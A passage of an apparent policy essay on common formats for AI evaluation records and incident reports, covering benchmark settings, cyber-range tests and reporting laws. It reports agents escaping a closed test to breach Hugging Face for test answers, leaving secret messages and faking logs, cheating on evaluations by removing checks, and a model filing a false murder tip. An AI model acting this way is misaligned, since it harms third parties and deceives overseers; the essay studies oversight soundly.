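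The occupation of Germany could have affected the work more directly. At the 1949 assembly, Allied control authorities represented the American, British and French zones, and Valensi's list has no entry for the Soviet one. West Germany attended in its own right by 1951 but was not among the ten countries in the trials. Valensi does not explain its absence, and it is not clear that occupation kept it out. Germany's location made it a natural transit country, so its participation might have produced more evidence on transit calls.

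No country from the Soviet bloc took part in the trials either, but the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria attended the assembly that decided to hold them. That assembly dealt with more than 150 questions and adopted all its recommendations unanimously. The signalling recommendations of 1954 were also unanimous. Study groups settled most differences before an assembly voted, so a unanimous vote is little evidence of how much disagreement there had been, but it does show that no government was willing to vote against the result.

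Administrations may also have favoured their own manufacturers, but the CCIF reduced the grounds for conflict by letting each country build the trial equipment in its own way. In 1955 it wrote final specifications that were very detailed but designed to suit every type of equipment in use in these countries. This probably slowed the drafting, but it meant that no administration had to give up its usual suppliers.

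The best-documented disagreement was over whether to use one signalling frequency or two. Countries that wanted transit to grow may have been motivated by the income as well as the service. But without a list of the countries on each side, we cannot tell whether those that earned most from transit preferred two frequencies.

Valensi's history records little political conflict over signalling, and the only long interruption he attributes to politics is the war. But he was the CCIF's director and had good reason to leave quarrels out. He ended the history by praising the "loyal, harmonious and effective" cooperation at all the committee's meetings. The national administrations' letters and their manufacturers' archives would be better places to look for quarrels.

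## What a shared AI evaluation format must specify

In the CCIF's trials, manufacturers in different countries built compatible signalling equipment from the same written specifications. Published AI results rarely include enough detail for another laboratory even to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models). For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

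Developers' reports were the least complete. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both published results, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers filled in none. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Only one party reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so that comparison covers a small part of the data, and nobody could check most scores against another source.

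### The model and the tasks

A model's name does not fully identify it, because developers change models without renaming them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one 32-step range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

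If a report omitted the model version, a reader would find scores of 30% and 60% for what looks like one model. These runs alone do not show that the newer version was better, since two equally capable versions could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range that no earlier model had passed, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The company running the model can also affect the score. Some providers limit how much text a model can take in at once, or store its numbers less precisely to save computing power. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from public testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to record the provider. The Network also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch a faulty copy.

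The record must also identify the exact tasks. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, which they trace to accuracy on one part of a particular version, MATH-500. The mix of easy and hard tasks also affects the overall score. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. If each level has equal weight, the overall score is 33% with the Elite level included and 44% without it.

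### Prompts, settings and tools

A model may fail a task because of how the instructions are worded. Evaluators therefore try different prompts and settings to find out what it can do, which is called elicitation. If they choose the prompt using the same tasks that produce the final score, they may pick one that happens to suit those tasks, and the score will be too high.

The Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. This protection makes the final score less precise. If a model's true success rate is 20%, a test of 100 tasks measures it to within about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence. If only 25 tasks are left for the final score, the margin doubles to about 16 points. The Network also says the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages.

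Unequal effort can also distort a comparison. AISI did not tune its cyber tests for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and acknowledged that it may have slightly underestimated their best performance, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The Network asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, as well as those they used, so that others can judge whether a test was fair.

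Temperature and reasoning effort need particular care. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, although answers can vary even at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. More effort costs more and usually improves the score, especially in advanced mathematics.

Tools can change the task itself. A model may fail to multiply two twenty-digit numbers unaided but will almost always succeed if it can run a program. For an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, the record should describe the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and returns the results to it.

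### One attempt or ten

The effect of allowing more attempts depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, some much easier for the model than others, and attempts at each task are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | Number of tasks | Expected solved with one attempt | Expected solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 10.0 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 19.9 |
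| 10% | 30 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 49.4 |

The model's expected score is 20% with one attempt per task (pass@1) and about 49% with ten attempts if one success is enough (pass@10). If the model had to succeed all ten times, it would score about 3.5%. An evaluator who wants to know whether an attacker could eventually succeed might choose pass@10, while a business that needs the right answer every time would care more about the score for succeeding all ten times.

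The 49% pass@10 score cannot be calculated from the 20% pass@1 score. Pass@10 would be 89% if every task had a 20% chance of success on each attempt, but only 20% if the model always solved 20 tasks and never solved the other 80. The record therefore needs the number of attempts and successes for each task as well as the total score.

With those counts, another laboratory can estimate the score for fewer attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task succeeded, the estimated chance that *k* attempts would include at least one success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task with two successes in ten attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The formula cannot give a score for more attempts than the original laboratory made.

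A confidence interval shows how far chance might have moved a result. If the model solves 20 of the 100 tasks with one attempt each, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%. If it solves 49 with ten attempts each, the interval is about 39% to 59%. The intervals do not overlap even though the model and tasks are the same, so the number of attempts must be recorded even when a confidence interval is given.

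The interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Suppose the laboratory averages the ten attempts at each task, which again gives an expected score of 20%. The margin is about 1.8 percentage points either way for these 100 tasks, but about 5.7 points for similar tasks in general, because a different 100 might have been easier or harder. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists confusion between different notions of performance as a common fault in benchmark reporting. To show how evaluators could separate these notions, NIST researchers tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and used statistical models that also estimate how difficult each task is.

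### Time and tokens

A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and evaluators usually limit how many it can use on a task. AISI has found that raising the limit changes a model's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field appears to progress. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports AISI's July 2026 estimate that growth in the length of cyber tasks models could complete was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

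AISI expects the cost per success to fall and then rise as the token budget grows. Very small budgets produce few successes, so each one is expensive. At large budgets, the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem. AISI's tests with Irregular followed this pattern.

The record should count input tokens, which a model reads, separately from output tokens, which it writes, because their prices differ. Claude Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. One commentator estimated that a 100-million-token attempt cost $12,500 by pricing every token as output. Crosley points out that this is the maximum. If nine-tenths of the tokens were input, the attempt would cost $3,500.

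Expensive tests also tend to have fewer runs. For some models on The Last Ones, AISI averaged 15 runs for budgets up to 10 million tokens but only five for budgets up to 100 million, so the results at the larger budgets are less certain.

### Safeguards, scoring and grading

Developers train models to refuse some requests and add other safeguards against misuse. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards block 40% of the tasks regardless of difficulty. It would score about 60% with the safeguards off and 36% with them on. The higher score measures what the model can do, and the lower score measures what it does for a user who doesn't try to bypass the safeguards. The Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, why, and any methods they used to bypass them.

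The scoring rule can matter as much. In its ten attempts at The Last Ones, the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI could have reported the same runs as 69% of steps completed, 30% of attempts successful, or a range solved. Irregular used different rules within a single report. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on one group of tests, and on another it solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) at least once. The higher figure does not show that the second group was easier, because the model only had to solve each challenge once.

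A program can check a password or a number, but an essay or a research plan needs a judge, which is often another AI model. Suppose human experts would accept 40 of a model's 100 answers. An AI judge that accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones would pass 38 of the 40 good answers and 6 of the 60 bad ones, for a score of 44%. If the experts would accept 80 answers from a better model, the same judge would give it 78%. The gap between the models would shrink from 40 points to 34, even though the judge's error rates were the same for both. The Network recommends checking AI judges against human grades on a representative sample. If the record included the two error rates, readers could correct the scores.

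### Contamination and cheating

Some tasks may have appeared in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 20 of 100 questions and can solve half of the other 80, it will score 60% instead of 50%. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions secret. A programme NIST announced in July 2026 tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

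A model can also pass without doing the task. The Network's examples include searching for answers online, removing software checks that fail, and finding solution files left in the test environment. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A record should therefore state whether the model had internet access, how the evaluators looked for cheating, and whether they counted runs with cheating as successes, failures or neither.

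Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Evaluators can report any output that mentions being tested, but a model may detect the test without mentioning it.

### The December 2026 cyber evaluation

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results from its hardest cyber range so far. With help from the security firm SpecterOps, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, which simulates a company network. AISI wanted to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a way into a network that had no deliberately planted route, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The table lists the conditions by field, using details from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test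 in five hours* (2026).

| Field | Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Models | GPT-6.2 Astra (a pre-release version), GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Task | Take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password |
| Prompt | The objective and nothing else |
| Tools and access | A computer running Kali Linux, a system for security testing, with a network connection but no account on the company's network |
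| Defences | Automated protection on the computers, but no security staff or other active defenders |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Typical run, GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens, $168 (medians) |
| Typical run, GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours, $429 (medians) |
| Successes, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |
| Successes, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Successes, GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

AISI began a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra, but an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The score is 100% if the evaluator excludes that run and 92% if it counts as a failure. Excluding it therefore seems right, but a shared format would need a rule for such cases.

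GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its independent runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which gives an interval of about 72% to 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra worked much faster, but these counts are no evidence that it was more likely to succeed.

Different limits would have changed the scores. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra could have succeeded in at most five of its 11 completed runs, because the median completed run took 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half of its runs. With a limit of 50 million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra could have succeeded in at most six runs. These estimates assume that the models would have worked the same way under a limit.

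Reports of a five-hour break-in refer to a single GPT-6.2 Astra run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

The models also had more access than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Because the error was in the range itself, more runs would have narrowed the confidence interval without showing how the models would have done on the intended network.

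Several other conditions limit the comparison with real companies. AISI turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations rely on. AISI noted that larger budgets, better scaffolds or human guidance could improve the models' results.

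### What the current texts standardise

Four current texts on testing AI models each cover part of what an evaluation record needs. None appears to specify a data format, meaning the names, units and arrangement of fields that would let one laboratory's software read another's results.

| Text | Status | What it mainly fixes |
|---|---|---|
| International Network's best practice | Published in July 2026 | Procedure, with a glossary |
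| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, released in January 2026 | Procedure, with a glossary |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Draft in preparation | Procedure and definitions |
| ITU-T F.748.77 | In force since December 2025 | Vocabulary and an outline procedure |

The Network's document is the most useful guide to what a record should contain. It calls for full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the model's version and provider, the exact version of the test code, and the settings for prompts and scoring. It also calls for the number of trials, the method of combining them and a measure of uncertainty. But it does not define a file format for this information. Two laboratories following it could record token budgets under different names, or count tokens differently, with one including only those the model writes.

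The guide also covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of a model's tendencies and of how much a model helps a human user. It also excludes tests of agents, although the Network says many of the same practices apply to them. Zero Energy was a test of agents, so the guide does not fully cover the kind of evaluation whose settings are hardest to record. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents are a priority for the Network's next guidance.

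The Network built partly on the US draft, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote for organisations that test language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Its last part covers the interpretation of results, which the Network's guide leaves out.

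ISO/IEC 42119-8 is a planned technical specification from two international standards bodies. ISO says it will provide definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing the quality, including the safety, of generative AI systems that answer written prompts with text. According to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It would standardise a kind of testing that the Network's guide leaves out. ISO also promises best practices for documentation, which could include a template, but its abstract does not mention a data format. Because the specification focuses on text prompts and responses, it probably would not fully cover an agent operating a computer network.

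The ITU text is the broadest. It covers foundation models, which are trained broadly and which developers can adapt to many tasks. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) summarises the text as a general workflow and a set of assessment dimensions. *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, from the digital policy project CADE, lists the six dimensions as functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and real-world applicability. In the workflow, assessors analyse what the assessment requires, prepare data, test the model, analyse the results and possibly publish them. They should use diverse data and reproducible methods, and disclose their measures.

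Shared names for these dimensions help people discuss results, but a laboratory could report "accuracy" after one attempt or after ten. A companion Recommendation, F.748.44, focuses more on benchmarks, and ITU lists chapters on test data, methods and tools, and on automated and manual evaluation. Neither Recommendation's summary mentions a rule for the number of attempts.

### How much a common format should fix

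The Network's members came close to discussing a format in December 2025, when they met researchers and companies in San Diego. They agreed that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and that report templates help. But according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they could not agree on how flexible a template should be, because evaluations differ so much.

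There is a good case for flexibility in the tests themselves. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, released in August 2026, which helps organisations design their own assessments instead of using the same tests for everyone. A shared record need not prevent this, because a hospital and a bank could test a model on different tasks and still record the model version, the number of attempts and the token budget in the same way. A small set of compulsory fields, with optional ones for particular kinds of test, would probably suit both.

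Some information should stay private. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would let evaluators withhold sensitive material, such as test data on biological weapons or methods for defeating safeguards. Publishing test tasks could also contaminate later tests. A format should therefore distinguish withheld information from information nobody recorded, since both would otherwise appear as blanks.

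### Formats that evaluators already share

Evaluators have made more progress on data formats than the official texts suggest. AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in 2024. Laboratories that use it produce logs with the same structure without negotiating a format. The Network recommends Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool, partly because they make tests easier for others to repeat.

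*Every Eval Ever* (2026) defines a common format for results from different tools. Each result is stored in a single JSON document, a text file with labelled fields that software can read, and can include the model's answers to individual tasks. The project provides automatic converters and a public database, which covers 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 evaluation formats. As with telephone signalling, a common design saves work, because each format needs only one converter to the common format instead of a separate one for each of the other 30.

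The format has fields for several of the settings discussed above, including the prompt template, temperature, token limit and reasoning setting. It also records whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. But the same model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and *Every Eval Ever* leaves users to sort out such duplicates, so its database may contain fewer distinct models than the listed total. Reuel and colleagues added a layer to match the names before comparing results.

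Their findings also show that a shared format does not by itself make records complete. Their evaluation results came from *Every Eval Ever* and already had a common structure, yet almost all lacked a basic setting. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. A converter cannot recover a token budget that the evaluator never recorded. Reuel and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records because evaluators have seldom adopted long forms and checklists. That makes the format easier to adopt, but someone else would have to require the missing fields.

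### Testing together

Institutes can use joint tests to find conditions missing from a record. If two institutes run the same model with the same recorded settings and their scores differ by more than chance would explain, some unrecorded condition probably differed.

One of the Network members' joint testing exercises, which AISI published in July 2025, aimed to improve methods for testing agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, where the tools and test environment strongly affect the result.

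The British and American institutes have also evaluated models jointly. In late 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. A shared conclusion carries more weight than two separate reports, but it gives outsiders less information about the format than two independent sets of scores would, because they cannot see where the institutes' results differed.

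## What a shared AI incident report must specify

A laboratory can decide what to record before it runs an evaluation, but an incident report follows an unplanned event. The people filing it may not yet know which model was involved, who was affected or whether the incident is over. They also have to decide whether the law requires a report. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in the summer of 2026, California officials concluded that the state's new reporting law did not apply.

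### Noticing that something happened

Developers can easily miss incidents in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of a model's inputs and actions, from cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search left out some tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August and found a fourth case, from January.

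Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. It judged only the same four cases to be serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would have needed about 77 working years, so detection on this scale depends on the judgement of an AI model. In this case, the model was from the same family as the models under review.

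The victim may also notice an incident before the AI developer does. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and shut down an intrusion in July, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment. The agents found a way out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

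OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It realised in July that its agents were responsible. California's reporting deadline runs from "discovery", which could mean either date. A report should therefore give both, along with the dates of the event itself.

### Deciding whether the event counts

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Three of its four categories require actual harm:

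- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and death or injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

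In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 10 August a state emergency official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on an investigation for which OpenAI had given them limited access. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

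This is fairly strong evidence of deception, although lawyers could still dispute whether the breach showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The evidence became public after the state had classified the event. Arnold and Llerena object in general to classifying events before the information about them is reported, because a developer or regulator often needs that information to decide whether an event meets the definition.

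OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A wider definition would bring in more minor events, and the state office that receives the reports told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach involving AI companies. Arnold and Llerena would use a wide definition for brief notices and keep the narrow one for more demanding disclosures. That seems reasonable, since California's form requires only four pieces of information.

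### The current texts compared

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, published a voluntary framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports from providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details how they can comply. The Act separately requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025 and cover network operators in general, including those that run AI services.

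| Text | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | An AI incident, meaning an event in which AI leads to harm | None | None fixed | 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident, such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
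| EU code of practice | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | As above | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, response, and later the root cause |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
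| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | An incident graded "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of over a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Provincial cyberspace authority, or the sector's regulator and police for critical infrastructure | Organisation and system, time, type, grade, impact, response, and later the likely cause |

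The California entries come from the statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. The New York deadline comes from a governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Another law firm, Davis Polk, identifies the recipient. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments the governor signed in March 2026.

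China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty covers what a model produces for users, not an agent breaking into a server.

Who must report also varies. In California, New York and the EU, the duty falls on the model's developer. Under China's cybersecurity measures, it falls on the operator of the affected network, who may not know that an AI agent was involved, or which one.

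### From severity to publication

Suppose an AI agent copies the personal records of two million people from a shopping site, and nobody is hurt. In China, the site's operator would have four hours to report. Under the EU code, the model's developer would probably have five days from learning of the model's involvement. In California, the developer would have to report only if the agent had also deceived it in a way that met the fourth category.

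A shared incident report should give the facts each authority needs to work out its own grade, including the number of people affected, the type of harm and the financial loss. It should give these instead of a single grade such as "serious", which cannot be translated from one authority's grading system to another's.

The deadlines also start at different moments. Suppose a developer notices strange behaviour on 1 March and concludes on 22 March that it was a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours would end on 25 March. If California counted from the day the developer noticed the behaviour, its 15 days would have ended on 16 March. A developer that is slow to decide could therefore report later in New York than in California, even though New York's time limit is shorter.

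None of the AI laws in the table requires incident reports to be sent to the affected organisation, although it may be the party that most needs to know. A hospital whose records an AI agent has copied would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data breaches, or on the developer's goodwill to find out.

California lets developers and members of the public file reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after weighing trade secrets and security. The statute does not list other states or foreign governments as recipients. The EU Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality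 agreements, and Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this provision.

The texts differ most on follow-up. A developer in California may amend its report if it learns more, but does not have to. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. China's measures require a final report within 30 days after the operator has dealt with the incident.

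From 2027 California will publish an annual summary that combines incidents and leaves out names. This protects companies, but it means the figures can't be added to another state's without risking double counting. If California counted five incidents and New York three, there could be anywhere from five to eight separate incidents, because some or all of New York's might also be in California's count. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, but leaves open how officials should sort through it.

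### Near misses, internal events and threatened harm

The OECD uses the separate term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a dangerous dose that a pharmacist catches in time. Under the EU code, a developer reporting a serious incident should include data on any related near misses it has seen. The code doesn't require a report of near misses, even repeated ones, if there has been no serious incident.

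California's law covers near misses only through its category for deception. This limits its 24-hour rule more than the wording might suggest, because the rule applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and is about to use it to attack a hospital's power supply. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft is not yet a critical safety incident and the deadline has not begun. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, but this section of the law would not require it to.

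Events inside a developer are another source of conflict. California's form has a field for them, so the legislature must have expected some reports on internal use. But the definition excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. In the Hugging Face case, the evaluators were testing hacking skills, not deception, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion probably did not apply. Another company could run much the same test but describe its purpose more broadly, and so have a better claim to the exclusion.

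The EU Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach had not been released. Lawyers could argue over whether that model's part in the breach fell under the Act, and whether a test meant to be closed became a real-world one when the agents escaped.

Unclear definitions are already affecting incident reporting in Europe. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the AI Office. The Institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers. Companies also have their own reasons to keep incidents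 quiet, but an unclear definition makes it easier for them to defend not reporting.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. The model filled in the tip form, saying it might have information about a murder listed there. The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

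The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the event. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which listed the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

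None of the texts in the table appears to have required a report. The incident seems not to have qualified under California's law, because nobody had died or been injured and the tip misled the police rather than the developer. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may fall below that. California encourages but does not require reports about models below the threshold. New York's law was not yet in force, and the incident would not have met its definition either.

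The EU Act would not have required a report either, since the tip caused none of the harms on its list and the event took place in the United States. China's measures apply to networks in China. Under the OECD's definitions, the tip was probably a hazard, because detectives could have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person, but reporting to the OECD is voluntary.

The answers would be different if detectives had acted on the tip and injured a suspect during an arrest. If the model was large enough, California might have treated this as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. Anthropic would then have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it discovered the incident as late as 7 October, the deadline would have been 22 October, more than three months after the tip.

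If the same thing had happened in Lyon with a model covered by the EU code, the developer would have had to report a serious injury within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, or a death within ten. Under New York's rule, the 72 hours would begin only when the company decided that the event qualified. A developer that rarely searched its logs could meet all these deadlines and still leave the police uninformed for months.

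### A minimum common record

A shared record should be short enough for a company to file while it is still investigating. California's four fields are too few because they omit the name of the model and the affected party. The OECD's 29 criteria cover much more, including the economic context and the data the system used, but a company would struggle to complete them all in the first days.

The table shows what a middle course might look like, using the Philadelphia case.

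| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | A random number from the first body to receive a report |
| Date of the event | 18 July 2026 |
| Date the developer detected it | Between 18 July and 7 October 2026 |
| Date the affected party learned of it | 7 October 2026 |
| AI system and developer | Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic |
| Setting | Developer's testing or internal use |
| Task | Think up and perform example tasks on random web pages |
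| What happened | The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder |
| Affected party | Philadelphia Police Department, United States |
| Harm done | None known |
| Harm threatened | Misdirection of a murder investigation |
| Status | Over; Anthropic is changing its training |
| Related reports | Anthropic's report and the police statement, October 2026 |

Separate fields for harm done and harm threatened would let authorities with different definitions use the same record without recoding it. The form should also allow a range of dates, as it does here for detection, and should distinguish "unknown" from "withheld".

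The list of harms needs an open category. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that general-purpose models work in so many areas that the harms they cause may vary widely in form, setting and victims. A false murder tip, for example, would fit badly into a list written for medical devices or self-driving cars.

More detail could come in a later report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice first where a full report would get in the way of stopping an incident. Their questions about the Hugging Face breach are a good basis for the later report: how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how the developer detected the breach, whether it had seen similar events before, and how it intends to restart testing safely. If the incident happened during an evaluation, the report could link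 to the evaluation record for the tools, safeguards and other settings.

National annexes would hold whatever depends on local law. California's would explain why the event was a critical safety incident, and China's would give the official grade and any clues to the source of an attack. The EU annex could identify the fundamental right at stake. Annexes should also hold trade secrets and details of unpatched software flaws, since describing those flaws publicly would help other attackers.

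California's law lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that follows the designated rules then complies with the state law too. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. A federal guidance document that included the common record could therefore replace both states' forms if its definitions and deadlines matched theirs closely enough.

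### Matching reports of the same event

The parties to an incident often know different things about it. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it knew what the intruder had done and when, but had not yet identified the developer of the models. OpenAI could name the models five days later. Software could have matched the two companies' reports by the victim's name and the dates, but not by model name.

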